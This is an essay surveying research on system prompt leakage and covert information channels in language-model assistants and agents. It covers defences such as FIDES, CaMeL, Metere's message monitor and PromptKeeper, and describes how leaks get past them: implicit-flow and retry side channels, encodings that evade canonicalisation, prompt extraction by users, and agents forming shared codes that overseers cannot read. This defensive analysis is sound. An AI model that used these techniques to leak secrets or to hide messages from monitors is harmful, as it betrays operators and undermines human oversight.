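Models can make mistakes even in plain copying. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce long strings made of two symbols and to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into program code. All three models often made mistakes, and their accuracy on longer inputs was frequently well below 50%. Wen and colleagues think that models keep track of their position partly by matching the last few symbols with the same sequence in the original, which fails if the sequence occurs more than once. They deliberately chose repetitive material, so the results are weak evidence about how well models copy a system prompt in ordinary English, and even weaker evidence about a 16-character key.

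These weaknesses make the model a noisy sender, but Lampson knew that noise slows a leak without stopping it. A user can ask for the same text several times and compare the answers, and can repair most errors in English prose from context. Context doesn't help with a random 16-character key, but if exactly one character is wrong, there are only 976 possible corrections.

A model that can run programs can use one to apply an encoding instead of working it out itself. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, could make their premise true. Many assistants now have one, so an operator who relies on the model being bad at encoding is relying on a weakness that developers are trying hard to remove.

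However, a more capable model does not necessarily leak more. The newer models in the Nevan campaign were generally better at keeping the code secret, although they were presumably also better at following complicated instructions. A model can be better at encoding a secret but less likely to do so when asked. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's warning about capable models applies mainly to filters, which have to handle whatever the model writes.

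### When the choice of fact matters more than the number of bits

In Schroeder de Witt's strategic confinement problem, the sender uses even a tiny channel to leak the most damaging fact. An operator who accepts that a few bits will get past any filter therefore can't assume that the leak will do little harm.

One could object that this is ordinary data compression, in which two parties who share enough background knowledge need only a short message. Schroeder de Witt partly agrees, but replies that the important difference is which information survives. Someone who compresses a customer's file wants to be able to reconstruct all of it, whereas a strategic sender keeps only the answer to one harmful question. The note acknowledges that researchers who study quantitative information flow had already measured leaks by their value to an attacker. In their models, the analyst usually decides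 beforehand what the attacker values, while strategic agents may choose for themselves.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a small leak does imply limited harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The first condition protects the operator only if the sender decides what to send. In a chat, the user decides that by asking a question. A chatbot appears to meet the condition if it has no goal of helping the user at the operator's expense, and so no reason to look for the most damaging line in its system prompt. But if it answers whether the refund limit is £200, the user still gets the most useful bit without any strategy on the model's part. The user's question also serves as shared knowledge, so the second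 condition fails too.

The user is still at a disadvantage compared with a strategic sender, because the user has not read the system prompt. Suppose the prompt tells an assistant not to mention that a product will be withdrawn next month. A malicious program would pick this fact to leak, while a user might never think to ask about it. The user can remove much of this disadvantage by asking an obedient model which of its instructions the company would least like customers to see, so that the model makes the strategic choice for the user.

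Meeting the third condition may not be enough to protect a yes-or-no fact. If an answer about the refund limit is wrong one time in ten, it carries only about half of the fact's one bit. That satisfies the condition but leaves the user 90% sure of the limit. Schroeder de Witt's stricter requirement elsewhere in the note, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact, fits this case better.

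The problem therefore applies even to a model that isn't trying to leak, as long as the user can direct it. It applies less to a model that consistently puts the operator first, although the user can still choose a test that makes such a model accidentally reveal a fact, through a telling refusal or by conspicuously avoiding a number.

Operators at least have a record of the user's questions and the description of any code. They may not have this advantage when models talk to each other. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can develop a shared code through repeated interaction without anyone giving them one.

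## What can be closed, narrowed or only audited

Designers of secure operating systems could close a leaking channel, reduce its capacity, or leave it open and record its use. A chatbot's operator has the same options for replies. Closing the channel to a secret guarantees that no reply can reveal it. Narrowing it limits how many bits can leak, however they are encoded. Auditing guarantees neither, but it gives the operator a chance to notice a leak and withhold the reply or cancel a stolen key.

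### Keeping the secret away from the model

The surest way to protect a key is to leave it out of the system prompt. OWASP lists system prompt leakage among the main risks in language-model applications for 2025. According to Serpa and colleagues, OWASP warns operators not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security, and tells them to keep passwords and keys out of it.

An assistant can still use a service that requires a key. When a bank customer asks for a balance, the model writes a request naming the tool and the account. Ordinary software checks that the customer owns the account, adds the key, calls the database and gives the model only the balance. If the tool's results and error messages don't contain the key, it never enters the model's input. A different key would then produce the same replies, which satisfies noninterference for the key.

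Code can also enforce rules. For example, a program can reject any refund above £200 that the model proposes. The limit may not stay secret, because a user can request different amounts and see which succeed. If the limit is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,024, ten requests are enough to find it. But a user who knows the limit still can't exceed it. If the limit exists only in the system prompt, a user who persuades the model to ignore it can get a refund of any size.

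Some developers put keys in their system prompts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. Between 81% and 93.5% leaked their prompts, depending on the platform. When developers could not confirm a leak, the researchers counted it only if at least seven of ten answers agreed and two people judged it genuine. Consistent answers can still be invented, so the true rates may be lower. About 1.6% of the leaking applications exposed access details such as keys. One travel planner's system prompt contained the key to a mapping service.

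Every leak also revealed how the application was supposed to work, and OWASP's advice cannot prevent that. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) observes that only withholding the system prompt from the model gives perfect privacy, but then the prompt has no effect.

Operators can instead publish their system prompts, as Anthropic and xAI have done for their chatbots. Nobody gains anything by extracting public text, and users can see what the developer told the assistant to do. Publishing is easier for a company that owns the model. Jiang and colleagues point out that many operators build on widely available models, so the system prompt may be their main advantage over competitors.

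### Replies from a fixed menu

Under Lampson's masking rule, the operator would determine every reply. The operator's staff can approximate this by writing the replies in advance and having the model pick one by number, so that a program sends the matching text. With 32 possible replies, each choice carries at most five bits, so the 95-bit code from the Nevan campaign could not leak in fewer than 20 replies. This is closer to Lampson's restricted bill than to full masking because the model still chooses the reply.

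Suppose a shop's support assistant must choose from a fixed menu: give a delivery date, ask for a photo, offer a refund or call an employee. A customer writes in Polish that a lamp, meant as a present for Saturday, arrived with a cracked shade and that a replacement shade would be enough. A free-text assistant could answer in Polish, ask which lamp it is and explain whether a new shade would arrive in time. The menu assistant's only relevant options are to ask for a photo, offer an unwanted refund or call an employee, so the shop loses most of what it wanted a language model for.

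Blanks in the prepared replies would make them more useful. If a program fills in the delivery date from the order record, the date cannot carry anything from the system prompt, but if the model chooses the date from the next 365 days, the date can carry as many as 8.5 bits.

The operator also has to count replies across conversations, because users can pool what they learn. Four conversations of five replies each can carry as much information as one conversation of 20, and a busy shop would send 20 replies within minutes. A menu therefore slows the theft of a key but does not prevent it, unless the operator changes the key often or chooses the replies with a model that was never given the key.

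This trade-off between usefulness and security is general. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Their designs deliberately restrict agents so that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

### FIDES: labels and small answers

A system can also restrict only the text that might do harm. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built such a system at Microsoft, called FIDES, to stop planted instructions in emails and web pages from taking over an agent. It works as follows:

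1. FIDES labels each piece of data to show whether it is trusted and who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines them.
2. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
3. The main model can have a separate model, which has no tools, answer a question about the hidden text. It can require a yes or no, or a choice from a list, and the software blocks any other kind of answer.
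4. Before each tool call, a program checks the labels and blocks the call if it would break a rule.

FIDES ranks answer types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then lists, then free text. If a user asks the agent to schedule any meeting requested in recent emails, a separate model can check the emails for such a request and return yes or no. A malicious email may make that answer false, but it can pass only one bit to the main model. A rule can therefore accept an untrusted yes or no and still reject untrusted free text.

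Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks. They found that 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without label checks, and none against FIDES with the checks on. The table shows the share of tasks completed with OpenAI's GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
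| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES recovered some of the usefulness lost to the checks, except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The researchers did not test the restricted answer types because most of the tasks didn't need them.

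FIDES treats system messages as public, so it wasn't designed to protect them. If an operator labelled its system prompt as readable only by its own staff, every reply would inherit this restriction, because FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything the model has read. If the operator then applied the label check to replies as well as tool calls, the user would receive nothing. The operator would have to make exceptions for small answers, which would again limit replies to a menu.

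Costa and colleagues also accept some leakage. FIDES controls the data that goes into a tool call but not what an observer can infer from the order of calls. If an agent emails the sales team only when a secret budget exceeds a certain amount, the email reveals that the budget is above that amount. Their security model also excludes timing and the size of network packets. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read secret data.

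### CaMeL: a program that tracks its data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, relies more on ordinary code. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. A privileged model receives only this request and turns it into a short program. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The software that runs the program records that the address came from an untrusted email and can ask the user for approval before sending anything to it.

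CaMeL tags each value with capabilities, which record its sources and permitted readers. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, these tags don't grant access. Separate policies check them before each tool call. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, acknowledges that users have to write and maintain these policies and may tire of approving actions.

CaMeL assumes that the user is honest. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of CaMeL that checks a plan before running it, and states that both systems trust the user's prompt as well as the system prompt. CaMeL was therefore not built to stop a user who asks for its system prompt.

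CaMeL also has side channels, which its developers acknowledged, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025). In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) give the example of a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times, so anyone with the site's access log can find the number by counting the requests. They also describe leaks through error messages and running time. Both work for a security company, SentinelAI, and they present these leaks as design concerns without measuring them.

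Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a subtler leak in CaMeL, based on an example from the 1970s. Suppose a program must not reveal whether an account balance is above a certain amount:

1. The program sets two public values, `tmp` and `rich`, to true.
2. If the balance is above the amount, the program sets `tmp` to false, and CaMeL marks `tmp` as secret.
3. If `tmp` is still true, the program sets `rich` to false.
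4. If `rich` is true, the program sends an email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the change in step 3, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as secret and allows the email. When the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and the program sends no email. The recipient therefore learns whether the balance is high, although every value CaMeL checked before sending the email looked public.

Another leak comes from retries. A policy may block a program for one value of a secret and allow it for another, so whether the program is blocked reveals one bit of the secret. CaMeL runs its programs inside a retry loop that its tracking does not cover, so an attacker can test something new about the secret on each retry and recover all of it.

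Refusals can leak too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that has CaMeL-style tags and refuses to send text derived from private notes. An outsider learns about the notes if they can see the contents of a refused request, but not if they see only which tool the agent tried to use.

In Garby and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL with its policies on blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs without an attack. Their own agent, built in a language with a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference, completed about twice as many tasks and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures came from a task that told the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, after an attacker had replaced the file. The agent could complete such tasks only because its language lets a program explicitly declare untrusted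 data trustworthy, and the proof does not cover whether doing so is wise.

Operators can borrow these systems' idea of keeping sensitive values in variables. A shop's assistant could write a placeholder for a discount code, and a program could insert the real code only for customers who qualify. The model would never see the code, so no user could extract it from the model.

### Removing the hidden choices in a message

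FIDES and CaMeL control what agents do with data. Metere's monitor checks the messages agents send and tries to remove any hidden information. It passes outgoing text through a canonicaliser, which converts messages that look the same into a single standard form. The canonicaliser deletes invisible characters, replaces Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones, and puts the fields of a JSON record in a fixed order so that their order carries no information.

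The monitor also gives each destination a budget of bits that refills at a set rate. It estimates how much hidden data a suspicious message might contain, deducts that amount, and delays or cancels messages once the budget runs out. To limit the timing channel, it can release messages at fixed intervals, much as Lampson wanted a supervisor to control a program's effect on system load. Merely rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open.

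In Metere's tests, the default settings removed all the information hidden in invisible characters, look-alike letters and field order. They removed none of the information hidden in word choice, Base64 or the number of spaces, though the monitor flagged every such message. The result for spaces is odd, since the paper also shows the canonicaliser removing extra spaces. With every defence active, the test programs recovered nothing from any of the text channels.

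Metere calls what remains "residual capacity", but the tests measure only how much information particular encoders got through, so another encoding could still work if the result is zero. Metere also works for Enclawed, which shares its name with the product, and so has a commercial interest in the results.

The monitor does little against someone who asks for a system prompt in YAML. Invisible characters help a sender hide a message from people who read the visible text, but here the secret is in the visible text and the user is meant to read it. The canonicaliser preserves everything a person can see, so a plain list of the assistant's rules comes out unchanged. A separate stage can block values that the operator has marked as sensitive, which might catch a key but not a paraphrased policy.

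In Metere's strongest text defence, another model rewrites the whole message. That could protect a system prompt's exact wording, but a faithful rewrite keeps the prompt's meaning and probably any key in it. Even with a perfect monitor, an agent can send one bit by staying silent.

### Detecting a leak and replacing the reply

Where the five-word overlap filter compares wording, PromptKeeper uses the probabilities that the model computed while writing the reply. If *p* is the system prompt, *x* the user's message and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ the reply's tokens, it calculates the average

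> *M* = (1/*n*) Σ log Pr(*r*ᵢ | *p*, *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁).

PromptKeeper scores each reply by the probability the model assigns to its words given the system prompt. A reply that repeats the prompt usually scores high, because its words are easy to predict from it. Before deployment, the operator collects scores for replies written with and without the system prompt. PromptKeeper then checks which group a new reply resembles more. This check needs no extra run of the model, but it does need access to the probabilities, which many commercial interfaces restrict, so Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper only on open models.

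PromptKeeper's test averages over the whole reply, so ten tokens of a key in a 500-token answer make up only 2% of the score. It also treats any influence of the system prompt as leakage, although following the prompt is the assistant's job. The main experiments set the test to accept only 5% of replies like those written with the prompt. If replies in ordinary conversations resemble these, PromptKeeper would replace most of them.

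Jiang and colleagues report that their system, PromptKeeper, preserved the assistant's abilities. But Yang and colleagues compared seven defences, including PromptKeeper, and found that detecting leaks in the output gave stronger protection only by making the applications less useful.

PromptKeeper's treatment of detected leaks is more persuasive. Because a refusal can confirm a user's guess, PromptKeeper has the model answer again using a dummy prompt of the same length and language that contains only general instructions. A user who asks for the system prompt may then receive the dummy instead. If the model repeats it consistently, even researchers who check for consistent answers could mistake it for the real prompt.

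The user might still detect the replacement. A bank's assistant might suddenly be unable to give its name, or might give investment advice that its real instructions forbid. Writing a second reply also takes time, so the user might notice the delay.

Other defences replace the text of the system prompt with vectors, lists of numbers that steer the model in the same way but don't spell out words. Yang and colleagues tested two of these, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, and found that they also strengthened protection but reduced usability. The researchers' own method, AREA, keeps the text and adds vectors after the secrecy instruction to hold the model's attention on it. It protected the prompt as well as the two earlier methods did, and its usability was more than 33% better on average. All these methods require access to the model's internals. A model that follows its instructions can also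 still reveal their content through its behaviour.

Auditing with a marker string takes much less work. The operator adds a random string to the system prompt and searches replies and public websites for it. A 16-character marker could not plausibly appear there by chance. If the search finds nothing, the operator learns little, because a user may have obtained a paraphrase, a translation or only the part without the marker. After a match, the operator can cancel a stolen key but cannot make a leaked policy secret again.

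### When a refusal is good enough

Training a model to refuse, or demanding secrecy more firmly in its system prompt, lowers the chance of disclosure but sets no upper limit on it. About 52% of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' survey had instructions against disclosure. Refusal can work well, as it did for the fifty models that resisted Nevan's agent, but a single user who extracts a prompt can publish it for everyone.

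Refusal is therefore reasonable for secrets whose publication would do little harm, such as an assistant's tone or its list of off-topic subjects. It takes almost no effort, stops casual requests and leaves the assistant free to write normally. It can also suit a secret that will soon expire, such as the name of a product due out next week, if an early leak would embarrass the company but do it little harm. A menu or a strict filter would make every conversation worse to protect information that the company is about to announce.
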